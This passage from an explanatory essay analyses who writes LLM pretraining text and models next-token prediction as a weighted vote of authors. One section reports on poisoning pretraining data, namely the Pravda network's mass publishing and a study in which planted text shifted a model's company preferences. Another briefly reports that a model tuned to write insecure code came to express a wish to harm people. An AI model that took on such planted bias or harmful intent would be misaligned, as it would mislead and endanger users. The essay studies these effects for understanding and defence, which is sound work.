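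So the share of visitors who write on a given day is certainly below 45%, and the men's share of the text may differ from their share of users. Pew's numbers imply 54 men and 46 women in every 100 users. To use invented proportions, if ten of those users wrote 90% of the comments in equal amounts and the other 90 wrote the remaining 10%, the men's share of the text would depend almost entirely on how many of the ten were men.

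| Men among the ten heavy writers | Men among all 100 users | Share of text by men |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 | 24% |
| 5 | 54 | 50% |
| 8 | 54 | 77% |

In the last row, the eight men write 72% of the comments. The other 46 men are about half of the light users, so they add about 5% more. All three rows are consistent with the same user survey. The age and education figures have the same weakness, since Reddit's heaviest posters could be students or retired engineers.

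### Newspapers, papers, books and code

User surveys don't help much with the other large sources, but how people produce these texts gives some indication of who wrote them.

Paid staff write the news, and an article's voice belongs partly to the outlet. Editors revise a reporter's draft and apply a house style. Articles also quote people, so a finance minister's words can appear in the corpus even if the minister never wrote any of it. Large outlets also dominate, with the BBC and the *Guardian* at the top of the Reddit-linked collection.

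Academic papers make up much more of the text than their authors' numbers would suggest. In the Olmo 3 mix they were the largest source after general web pages. Nearly all of their authors have had some research training, which puts them among the most educated people in the world. The crawler didn't go behind paywalls, so researchers who publish only in subscription journals are mostly missing. Papers are probably less Western than the rest of the English-language corpus, because China publishes more scientific papers than any other country and its researchers write many of them in English.

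Books are the least documented source, and outsiders can't look up who wrote the ones in GPT-3's training data. Developers who want to avoid copyright disputes can use books whose copyright has expired, which in most countries means that the author died decades ago. Such a collection leans heavily toward people born in the nineteenth century, most of them men, whose opinions about marriage or empire few readers would share today. Newer books would add a different group of authors, but also the risk of copyright disputes.

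Programming is a male-dominated occupation in most countries, so men presumably write most code. Whether this matters for values is less clear, since a sorting function expresses very few. Comments and forum answers can reveal more of a writer's attitudes, for instance in how patiently they explain a mistake to a beginner.

### How well the four descriptions hold up

There is strong evidence that corpora are mostly in English, because anyone can check the language of a text without knowing who wrote it. English is the most common language on the web, and the usual estimates put it at somewhat under half of pages. But that figure is a poor guide to any particular corpus, because the developer picks the languages. The Olmo 3 team kept only English web pages, while the Soofi S team set out to include German.

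Even within a single site, the share of English depends on what is counted. English accounts for about 7 million of Wikipedia's 66 million articles, or 11%. But Seets and colleagues also report that 45% of active editors work on the English edition, which has received 49% of page views since 2015. The article count understates English because bots have filled other editions with short entries. None of these figures shows how many people wrote in English as a second language, though there must be many.

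The description of the writers as "Western" has moderate support. Most of the measurements point that way, but many are old or count something other than authors. Most of the *AboutMe* sites that gave a location were American or British, but all of them described themselves in English. In 2011 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found that 84% of Wikipedia articles with a location tag were about places in Europe or North America. That figure describes the articles' subjects rather than their authors. A 2015 paper from the same institute found that contributors in low-income countries wrote more about high-income countries than about their own, so the articles may look more Western than the people who wrote them.

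Some of the missing authors are writing elsewhere. China has blocked Wikipedia on the mainland since April 2019, and readers there can use a similar site, Baidu Baike. Mandarin and Hindi are the world's second and third most-spoken languages, but their Wikipedias rank eighth and 25th in page views. A corpus that draws on Wikipedia for these languages gets only a small sample of what their speakers write.

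Whether the authors are mostly male depends on the source. There is strong evidence that Wikipedia's are, from nearly two decades of surveys that roughly agree. Reddit's users lean slightly male, but the gender split among those who write its posts is unknown. Academic papers, code and old books were probably written mostly by men, though the size of that majority is a guess. There is no good figure for the general web, which outweighs all of these sources combined. Some filters may push it toward men by dropping pages about women's fashion, but that is evidence about what the pages cover rather than who wrote them. Wikipedia's 80% male share therefore can't be assumed to hold for the whole corpus.

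The description "online-active" is partly true by definition, since people who never use the internet can't post on it, though books are again an exception. The more interesting claim is that a prolific minority writes most of what everyone else reads. The Wikipedia figures support this fairly well, and the Reddit figures are consistent with it. But we lack evidence that this minority has different values. Someone who makes a hundred edits a month to railway articles may have ordinary views on immigration.

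### Skews that the list leaves out

The usual list of skews in who writes pretraining text leaves out education. Among Reddit's users, the education skew is far larger than the gender skew, and in academic papers it is extreme. Quality filters add a little to it, as Gururangan and colleagues found with school newspapers. This skew could plausibly affect a model's opinions, because education is related to political and religious attitudes in many countries.

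Another omission is that many of the authors are organisations, as most of the site owners in *AboutMe* were. A hotel's website describes the sea view and leaves out the kitchen noise, whoever wrote the copy. The writer's age or gender matters little, because the hotel decided what the page should say. A corpus with a lot of such text may teach a model the manners of institutions, such as being upbeat and avoiding blame, as much as the opinions of any group of people. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is, and demographic surveys of users couldn't detect it.

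Occupation overlaps with education but is a separate factor. The individual site owners in *AboutMe* leaned toward the arts and media, while academic papers come almost entirely from researchers. Students made up about 40% of Wikipedia editors in the survey Hill and Shaw reanalysed, after their correction. People whose work involves little writing are likely to be scarce in every source. A nurse or a bus driver may have a lot to say about how people should treat each other, but their job doesn't involve publishing it online.

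Age is the hardest to judge because it varies so much between sources. Reddit's users are young, and so, probably, were many of Wikipedia's early editors. Academics and journalists are mostly working adults, and the people who wrote out-of-copyright books are dead. If Reddit is any guide to the rest of the web, which is far from certain, hardly any of this text comes from people who were over 65 when they wrote it. Authors also get older after they write. Someone who argued about politics on Reddit at 19 may now be 35 and hold different opinions, but the corpus contains only what she thought at 19.

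## In what sense is next-token prediction a vote?

A prolific minority's influence on a model depends on how training counts their text. The 70% for "tea" in the breakfast example follows from how training scores predictions. The same reasoning applies to every phrase in a corpus, so an ideal base model is a weighted average of the corpus's authors.

### Why the best prediction copies the corpus

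Each time the model predicts a token, the training program computes a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the author actually wrote. Confident mistakes therefore get the largest penalties. If a model puts 90% on "tea" and 10% on "coffee", its loss is 0.11 when the author wrote "tea" and 2.30 when the author wrote "coffee". Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss.

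Here is how three models would score on Ana and Ben's 40 sentences:

| Probability given to "tea" | Average loss | Entropy of the corpus | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.154 |

The loss is the sum of the last two columns. Entropy measures how unpredictable the text is. Even someone who knew the exact proportions could not be sure which drink comes next, so no model can have a loss below 0.611. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the corpus to the model measures how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus's frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. Training can't change the corpus, so it can lower the loss only by shrinking the divergence.

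The answer in the first row counts Ana and Ben equally, and the loss penalises it. Training therefore pushes a model away from giving each person an equal vote whenever people write different amounts.

Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, does the same calculation for text in general. Each distinct context, meaning the text that comes before a token, is like a separate breakfast question. The loss reaches its lowest possible value only if, for every context, the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which each token followed that context in the corpus. A model needs enough parameters to get close to this, and it can't match the frequencies exactly because the usual way of computing probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, including tokens that never followed the context.

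### A weighted average of authors

People wrote the text behind those frequencies, so one can split the frequencies up by person. Call the context *x* and a possible next token *y*. For each author *a*, three numbers matter:

- N_a, the number of tokens the author wrote
- p_a(x), the share of those positions at which the preceding text is *x*
- p_a(y | x), how often the author continues *x* with *y*

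The author then supplies N_a × p_a(x) occurrences of the context. Adding up everyone's occurrences, and dividing those that continue with *y* by the total, gives the ideal model's prediction:

p(y | x) = the sum over all authors of w_a(x) × p_a(y | x)

w_a(x) = N_a × p_a(x), divided by the same product summed over all authors

For "With breakfast I drink", Ana supplies 30 of the 40 occurrences, so her weight is 0.75 and Ben's is 0.25. The prediction is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10%, which is 70%.

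A weighted average of several people's probability distributions is a linear opinion pool, an idea that statisticians trace to Stone's *The Opinion Pool* (1961). Someone pooling a panel's forecasts normally chooses the weights in advance, perhaps giving more weight to experts with better records. In pretraining, developers set mixing weights for whole sources rather than individual authors, and the rest of an author's weight depends on how much they wrote and how well the prompt fits their writing.

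Linear pools have two attractive properties. If every author would say "tea" 60% of the time, so will the pool. The pooled probability of "tea" also depends only on each author's probability of "tea", not on how they divide the rest between "coffee" and "juice". According to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), linear pooling is the only method with both properties when there are more than two possible outcomes.

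Averages are less good at combining knowledge. Ranjan and Gneiting showed in *Combining probability forecasts* (2010) that averaging different, well-calibrated forecasts always gives a forecast that is badly calibrated and too cautious. Suppose one engineer thinks a bridge is 80% likely to hold and another, for unrelated reasons, says 85%. Someone who heard both sets of reasons might well say 95%, but no average of the two estimates can exceed 85%. An ideal base model is well calibrated about what people write next, but that doesn't make it well calibrated about whether bridges will hold.

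### One author with ninety posts

Suppose a town is arguing about a bypass. Carol writes 90 posts in favour, and 30 of her neighbours write one post each against. Every post begins "My view on the bypass is that we should". Carol supplies 90 of the 120 occurrences of that phrase, so an ideal model would continue the phrase in favour of the bypass with a probability of 75%, even though only one of the 31 authors, or about 3%, holds that view.

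Adding a phrase to the prompt can reverse the model's answer, even though the corpus and the townspeople's opinions stay the same. If "the school run" appears in 2% of Carol's posts and 20% of her neighbours', then adding it to the prompt leaves an average of 1.8 matching posts from Carol (2% of 90) and 6 from her neighbours (20% of 30). The probability of a continuation in favour falls to 1.8 out of 7.8, about 23%.

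*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) lists this behaviour among the objections to linear pooling. Pooling people's opinions and then updating on new evidence gives a different result from letting each person update first and then pooling with the original weights. Next-token prediction follows the first procedure. The second would still give 75%, because mentioning the school run doesn't change Carol's opinion or anyone else's. This behaviour looks like a flaw in a committee, since the order of business shouldn't affect the verdict, but it is a strength in predicting text because the phrase is a clue about who is writing.

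The same work notes that linear pooling can make opinions correlated even when they are independent for each individual. Suppose Ana writes "whilst" rather than "while" nine times in ten and, independently, drinks tea nine days in ten. Ben does each only one time in ten, also independently. If they write equal amounts, the probability of "tea" is 50%. After a prompt containing "whilst", Ana is 90% likely to be the writer, and the probability of "tea" rises to 82%. A user's spelling can therefore shift a model's answer on an unrelated subject.

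### Drawing a ballot from a hat

A language model gives a probability for each possible next token, and a program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities first. Temperature 1 leaves them unchanged, lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) the program always picks the most likely one.

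Sampling at temperature 1 resembles random dictatorship, a voting scheme discussed in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977). Everyone casts a ballot, one ballot is drawn at random, and the first choice on it wins. Sampling from an ideal model amounts to picking at random one of the places in the corpus where the prompt occurs and copying out what follows. Although the model samples one token at a time, the whole reply amounts to a single draw, because each token becomes part of the context and shifts the weight toward the authors who would have written it. Unlike Gibbard's voters, who have one ballot each, an author has one for every time the prompt occurs in their writing.

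Greedy decoding is closer to plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins outright. Here is how the bypass fares, treating the choice between "build" and "not build" as a single token:

| Procedure | Chance of "build" | Chance when the prompt mentions the school run |
|---|---|---|
| Draw one of the 31 authors at random | 3% | 3% |
| Sample at temperature 1 | 75% | 23% |
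| Sample at temperature 0.5 | 90% | 8% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, a survey of voting methods that involve chance, compares the two approaches when two people want option A and one wants option B. Majority rule always picks A, so on average people get their way two times in three. A proportional lottery picks A two thirds of the time, which lowers the average to five in nine but gives the minority a chance. Brandt points out that the lottery's probabilities can also be read as shares of something divisible, such as time. A chatbot answers so many people that its probabilities behave like shares. If a million users asked the 75% model about the bypass, about 250,000 would hear the neighbours' side, though each user would hear only one side.

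Greedy decoding resembles a plurality vote, but it counts tokens rather than opinions. Suppose 40 posts answer a question about the bypass with "Yes", 25 with "No", 20 with "Never" and 15 with "Absolutely not". Greedy decoding produces "Yes", although 60 of the 100 posts are against, because the opposing votes are split among three wordings. With sampling at temperature 1, an opposing answer comes up 60% of the time however the opponents word it. In a survey, Brandt calls the general property cloning-consistency, meaning that adding variants of one option leaves the chances of the others unchanged.

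Next-token prediction lacks some other familiar properties of elections. It violates one person, one vote, and it violates anonymity, the requirement that it shouldn't matter who casts which ballot. If Carol swapped opinions with one neighbour, a vote among the 31 authors would come out the same, but the model's probability of "build" would drop from 75% to less than 1%. Tokens are anonymous in a sense, because each counts the same whoever wrote it, at least until developers filter and reweight them.

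The main advantage of drawing a ballot from a hat is that it resists strategic voting. A ballot matters only if somebody draws it, and then its first choice wins, so a voter can never gain by lying. Gibbard proved that when voters rank the options without ties, any scheme that rules out profitable lying must be a lottery over schemes that each either depend on a single voter or restrict the outcome to two fixed options. He considered all such lotteries "grossly defective" ways for a community to decide. The argument against lying carries over to an author with one post to write, who helps their side most by writing honestly. But Gibbard's voters each have one ballot, while an author can add any number of posts to a corpus. If Carol writes 900 posts, her side's share rises to 97% without her misrepresenting her opinion.

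### Attempts to put more ballots in the hat

Baum (2024) argues in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that research on voting defines manipulation too narrowly, as lying about one's preferences. Someone can also change the result by changing who counts as a voter, how the system measures voters' views or how it combines them. His paper is about AI systems designed to follow a society's values, and one of his examples is an actor who mass-produces artificial voters. Mass publishing does much the same to a corpus, and is closer to adding fake votes than to lying about one's preferences.

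The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites unrelated to the newspaper. It had about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the sites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than original articles. The American Sunlight Project, which investigated the network, concluded from how the sites behave that their likely audience was chatbots rather than people. Its researchers call the practice "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, but describe the aim only as a "potential intent".

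To influence a base model, the network's pages have to reach the web archives, survive the developer's filters and then change the model's answers. There is good evidence only for the first step. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that the number of English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl holds roughly two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in a single crawl, they would make up about 0.002% of it.

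The evidence on filters is mixed. DFRLab gave the opening of known propaganda articles to Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, to see whether it would continue them word for word. It reproduced an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine almost exactly, and Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. Yet the model reproduced nothing from a site run by another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, which had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them. DFRLab couldn't use this method on the Pravda network because most of its pages are newer than the model's training data.

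Deduplication should make reprinting less effective, but how well it works depends on the developer. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, an open collection of filtered web text. FineWeb removes copies within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online gets another vote each time it is crawled. Removing copies across all crawls would have left 58 million of these articles, so each one counts about twice on average.

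An author's weight also grows when others withhold their text. Li and colleagues sorted state media into government-controlled outlets and independent broadcasters such as the BBC. Under the outlets' 2025 classification, the controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Under the 2022 labels, it rose from 33% to 82%. Most of the recent jump came from independent publishers asking crawlers to stay away, while the number of controlled pages changed far less. State media as a whole supplied only 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, so controlled outlets went from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%. State media's share of pages is much larger in languages with little web text. They supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages, and well over half of those come from controlled outlets.

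The dispute over whether mass publishing works is mostly about chatbots, which can also search the web. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's narratives about a third of the time, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence of grooming in a small audit and attributed the references to Kremlin-linked sites to information gaps, which leave a chatbot with few other sources on some topics. Neither study shows what pretraining contributed, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a page its model never trained on.

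The formula suggests that the two explanations are closer than they sound. An author's weight for a given prompt is their share of the text that fits that prompt. A network that writes 40,000 pages about subjects everyone covers gets almost no weight on those subjects, but if it writes 40 pages about a village that nobody else mentions, it gets nearly all the weight on prompts about that village. The second case is like an election district where only one party's supporters vote.

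A controlled experiment partly supports this. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text containing a small amount of planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then tested which company each model preferred in comparisons it had not been trained on. Without planted text, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the chosen company 52.5% of the time. One planted token in every 100,000 raised this to 63.7%. Such a large effect from so little text would make sense if few other pages compare the two companies directly.

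But a hundred times as much planted text raised the preference only to 71.5%, so the effect was far from proportional to volume. Most of the effect disappeared after supervised fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues also estimate that filters like Olmo 3's would discard about 17 of every 18 pages carrying such text. The filters drop ordinary pages of the same type nearly as often, so they aren't recognising propaganda.

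Some developers remove suspect sources from the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a pipeline that excludes domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and screens the remaining Russian-language text by topic. The stated reason is that unfiltered text could teach the model one-sided content that justifies military aggression. If training text is a kind of vote, this seems a sensible response to ballot stuffing, though it also gives the developer a say in who can vote.

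### Where real models depart from the formula

The formula describes an ideal model that has seen every context often enough to give reliable frequencies. Most prompts longer than a sentence appear nowhere in the corpus verbatim, so both the numerator and the denominator are zero, and a real model has to generalise from similar text. Thrampoulidis points out that when a model has more parameters than it needs to fit the training text, infinitely many settings can fit that text equally well. These settings agree on contexts in the corpus but may differ on others, and the details of the training method determine which one the model ends up with. The "ballots" alone therefore don't determine the model's answer to a new question.

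It is also doubtful that a model keeps track of individual authors. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) analyse next-token prediction with a formula of the same form as the one above, but with hidden concepts in place of authors. A concept might be a topic, a sentiment or a style, and its weight is its probability given the prompt. They prove that, with enough data, a flexible enough model and some further assumptions, the model's internal representations approximately encode the logarithms of those weights. Their experiments with simulated data and three families of real models were consistent with this. If this is roughly right, a model infers the kind of text rather than which of several million people wrote it. Someone who never wrote about bypasses would then still have, in effect, a vote on them, which the model fills in from people who write like her.

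Since the authors weren't voting, they wrote only about what bothered or interested them, and residents who are happy with the present road may not have mentioned it. An election also leaves out people who stay home, but they at least know it is happening.

Authors also write down opinions they reject. A historian quotes a slaveholder's defence of slavery, and a fact-checker repeats a false claim before correcting it. The term p_a(y | x) is the probability that author a writes y after x, whether or not she believes it. Suppose 20 of Carol's neighbours begin their posts by quoting her sentence in order to argue with it. The corpus now contains her sentence 110 times and the neighbours' own 30 times, and the probability of a continuation in favour of the bypass rises from 75% to 79%. A model can learn from the surrounding words to treat a quotation differently from a sincere statement. But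 when the prompt doesn't indicate whether a quotation is coming, the neighbours' rebuttals count partly for Carol.

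## Does a base model have values of its own, or only a range of authors it can imitate?

Many researchers think a base model has no opinions of its own, only a huge range of authors it can imitate. Given the opening of a post by Carol, it will continue with an argument for the bypass, and given the opening of a post by one of her neighbours, with an argument against it. On this view, a base model doesn't hold the average opinion of its authors, even if it is a weighted average of them, and asking whose values it has makes no sense.

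### Two camps are not one moderate

Suppose half the posts about a town's bypass come from people who rate it 9 out of 10, and half from people who rate it 1. The average rating is 5. A model trained on these posts, given a prompt with no clue about the writer, will put about half its probability on 9, half on 1 and almost none on 5. "Neutral" would be a poor description of this model, because nobody in the town is neutral and the model almost never writes a neutral rating.

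Yes-or-no questions can hide the difference. Say the town is also arguing about an airport and a car park. One camp says yes to each proposal 90% of the time, and the other says yes 10% of the time. Compare a model of both camps, in equal numbers, with a model of one undecided resident who says yes to everything half the time:

| | Two opposed camps | One undecided resident |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to the first proposal | 50% | 50% |
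| Yes to the second, after a yes to the first | 82% | 50% |
| Same answer to all three | 73% | 25% |

A survey that puts each question in a fresh prompt can't distinguish these models. They differ only when several answers appear in the same text, because the first answer is evidence of which camp the author belongs to.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) generated an encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles. A third of its imaginary authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed everything in both, contradictions included. Nothing in the text identified the authors. He then trained a small model on the articles. Of the articles the model generated, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the type who believes everything. A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the model's internal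 state halfway through an article with 98% accuracy. When he set the model's starting state to the average for the first type, 89% of the articles it generated fitted that type.

Because the model contradicts itself from one article to the next, Andreas concludes that the beliefs it expresses belong to whichever author it is imitating, not to the model as a whole. For ordinary text, he gives the example of a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". If the model happens to continue with "sentient", it then has to predict what else a person who believes rutabagas are sentient would say.

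Real models track their authors less cleanly than this toy model, but they do so to some extent. In an earlier study that Andreas describes, a model trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, without their star ratings, developed a single internal unit that predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy. Raising or lowering that unit's value changed the tone of the reviews the model wrote.

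### Simulators and selected characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) makes the objection most forcefully, using the example of a chatbot playing twenty questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it, whereas the chatbot never picks one and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the same answers. Shanahan and his co-authors think the model treats characters the same way, maintaining a range that fits the conversation so far and narrowing it with each new sentence.

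"Role Play with Large Language Models" borrows some of its vocabulary from a writer who goes by Janus, who called the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. On this view, a simulacrum can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none, "not even simulated versions", and the base model has no authentic voice underneath the roles. When a user provokes a chatbot into making threats, the threats show only that the corpus contains writing by people who make threats, not what the model is really like.

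This seems right as far as it goes, but a base model can still be more likely to produce some characters than others. Andreas's model produced the three types in nearly equal proportions because he had put them into the encyclopedia in equal proportions. If 80% of the authors had been of the first type, most of the model's articles would have been too, and the model would still have had no beliefs. Uneven proportions are therefore enough for a base model to carry the skew of its authors.

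Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model as a mixture over the hidden states of its speakers, such as their moods, beliefs and goals. This is the weighted average from the previous section, with states in place of authors. They argue that the mixture approximates how people in general talk, assuming the corpus is representative. The filters and mixing weights described earlier give good reason to doubt that assumption.

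Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The three work at Anthropic and credit the idea to Andreas, Janus, Shanahan and others. One piece of evidence is that a model trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people. On this account, each training example raises the probability of characters who would have written it, and someone who secretly plants security holes is more likely to be malicious in general. Explicitly requesting insecure code in the training prompts largely prevents the effect, since a helpful person would also comply.

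Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, and one of their tests complicates it. They wrote prompts in which a user says that heads will mean one task and tails another, flips a coin, and stops before giving the result. One task was among those Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers, such as a probability puzzle, and the other was among those it most avoids, such as planning to poison a city's water. The tuned model gave a much higher probability to the result that led to the preferred task, even though it was completing the user's words and not the Assistant's. The base model stayed near 50% on most versions.

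This does not prove that base models have no preferences. The test used the tuned model's preferences, and a fair coin comes up heads about half the time in most text, so a good predictor would answer 50% whatever its authors care about.

### Asking GPT-3 to be somebody

If a base model can imitate many authors, a researcher should be able to get it to imitate a particular group of them. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) tried this with GPT-3 in *Out of One, Many*. People who write online are not a representative sample of voters, so GPT-3's unprompted text reflects the wrong mix of people. The researchers supplied the right mix themselves, a method they call silicon sampling.

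"Out of One, Many" gave GPT-3 short first-person backstories based on real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. Each backstory included details such as race, gender, age, ideology, party and churchgoing. GPT-3 then completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers compared its prediction with the person's reported vote.

| Election | Republican share in the survey | GPT-3's average probability of a Republican vote | Individual votes matched | Matched among pure independents |
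|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% | 53% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the 2020 result can't come from memorized text about that election's outcome. Some of the success may come from the backstory, though, since it includes the person's party. GPT-3 matched 97% of strong partisans each time, but did little better than chance for independents who lean toward neither party. Political scientists also find these voters hard to predict.

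Two further tests relied less on party labels. In one, GPT-3 was again given real people's backstories and listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Human judges attributed 61.7% of the lists written by people, and 61.2% of those written by GPT-3, to people. In the other, the researchers gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to eleven survey questions and had it predict the twelfth. Correlations between answers, such as between churchgoing and party, were about as strong in GPT-3's data as in the survey.

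Other papers have extended the method. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024) replaced the list of traits with about 10,000 life stories written by a model, and its simulated answers matched three Pew surveys more closely than those from simpler prompts. *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024) dropped individual respondents and used only a group's demographic make-up. Its 5,441 responses cost only 70 cents, but the simulated party supporters tended toward extreme choices on presidential candidates.

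Later attempts have mostly found too little variety. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated answers with the World Values Survey, an international survey of moral and political attitudes, and found that they retained only about 24% of the human variance. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes 19 preregistered studies that built "digital twins" of specific people from detailed data about them. The twins' answers correlated with those of the real people at only about 0.2. The low correlation doesn't contradict Argyle and colleagues, who never claimed to simulate individuals, but the missing variety counts against the broader hope that a model contains a population.

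The example of the two camps suggests another possible failure. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) reports that a simulated population can match the human answers to every question taken separately, yet consist of members whose combinations of answers no human gives. In the main tests, the simulated populations resembled the real one less than a baseline that reproduced only the answer shares for each question.

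Kang and colleagues would blame much of this on post-training, because most simulations use tuned assistants told to play a part, and post-training deliberately gives an assistant one consistent voice. They compared base and tuned versions of seven models on five collections of conversations. The tuned models predicted their own sentences much better than real people's, while the base models predicted both nearly equally well. This is a good reason not to attribute the tuned models' failures to base models. Short backstories are still a problem, however. Kang and colleagues stress that a handful of traits fits a great many people, so two runs from the same backstory can produce two different lives without the model having made any error.

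### Three senses in which a base model can lean

A disposition is a stable tendency to answer or act one way when the prompt leaves the matter open. A base model could have a disposition in three senses, none of which requires it to believe anything.

A base model's default is the spread of answers it gives when a prompt raises a question but offers little clue about the writer. To measure it, a researcher would write many versions of a neutral prompt, record the probability of each answer, and report the whole spread, since a moderate average could come from moderate answers or from a mix of opposite extremes. Researchers who use silicon sampling to correct a skewed default assume that one exists. But no prompt is completely free of clues about the writer. A numbered question suggests an exam or a survey, and even its spelling makes some authors more likely than others.

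A model may be able to express two views but need much more prompting for one of them. In the bypass example, mentioning the school run was enough to make the neighbours' view the likelier one. If Carol had written 900 posts instead of 90, the same phrase would have left the probability of a post in favour at 75%, and the model would have needed another clue before the neighbours' view became likelier. A researcher could measure this by adding hints one at a time and counting how many are needed to make a given view the likelier one. It would also be worth checking how well the model then expresses that view, because it may caricature a group that wrote little.

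A model's tendency to change its answers to fit a persona seems to partly survive training. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how far a persona in the prompt shifts a model's answers, before and after training. The shifts generally kept their direction, but their strength changed unevenly, so a model could become more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to a particular attribute.

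Two base models that give similar answers may already be disposed to change differently under the same slight tuning. To test this, one could briefly tune both on the same examples, unrelated to the values in question, and then compare their answers. One could also tune copies of a single model toward opposite views and count how many examples each copy needs to adopt its view.

Some evidence suggests that this hidden kind of lean exists. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compared a model that had ordinary pretraining with one whose pretraining included material meant to give an assistant character certain values. At the end of pretraining, the ordinary model scored 49.3% on a test of those values and the other scored 52.1%, a gap that could easily be chance. Most of the difference appeared only after post-training. But the post-training was designed to bring out that character, so neutral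 post-training might have revealed less.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies persona vectors, which are patterns of internal activity that go with a trait. Adding one while the model runs makes the trait more pronounced. Vectors taken from early in pretraining still worked on the finished assistant. The paper concludes that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how pronounced it is, which seems stronger than the test allows. Pushing a model toward a trait shows that the model can express it, but is little evidence that the model would do so by itself.

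### Do the measurements hold still?

A leaning is worth attributing to a model only if it persists when the question is asked differently. Much of the evidence suggests that leanings don't persist. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites earlier work by Dominguez-Olmedo and others in which models' survey answers changed with the order and labels of the options. Researchers can average over orders, as the value test in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* did, but this helps only with variations they have thought of.

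The values a model expresses also depend on the length of its answer. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested base and tuned versions of five models on 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps taking your food. They first had each model choose an action, and inferred from its choices how it ranked 301 values, such as honesty and privacy. Then they asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of importance, and ranked the values by how early they appeared. For the base models, the rankings from choices bore very little relation to the rankings from arguments. Tuning improved the match modestly. Rankings from 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than either did with rankings from 5.

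Part of this may be a problem with the test, because base models are poor at following instructions and may not have put their arguments in order of importance. A mixture of authors doesn't fully explain it either. Single replies would disagree because each may come from a different kind of author, but those differences should largely average out over more than a thousand dilemmas. One explanation that fits the theory is that the format itself helps indicate what kind of person is writing. People who tick a box and people who write out twenty arguments are represented in different parts of the corpus, and a base model could have a steady default for each without having one that covers both.

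Nair and Wang found that the models were more consistent on everyday dilemmas than on 63 questions about public issues such as crime and automation. Perhaps authors agree more about everyday dilemmas, so it matters less which author the model is imitating when it answers them.

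## Whose opinions and psychology do models resemble?

Researchers usually measure a model's leanings by giving it the questionnaires that pollsters give to people. If its answers to several hundred questions come close to those of, say, retired Canadians, they call it representative of that group. The method takes little work because the human answers already exist. But most of these studies tested tuned assistants, and the best-known ones date from 2023, so their results apply more to old products than to base models.

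### Politics, income and education

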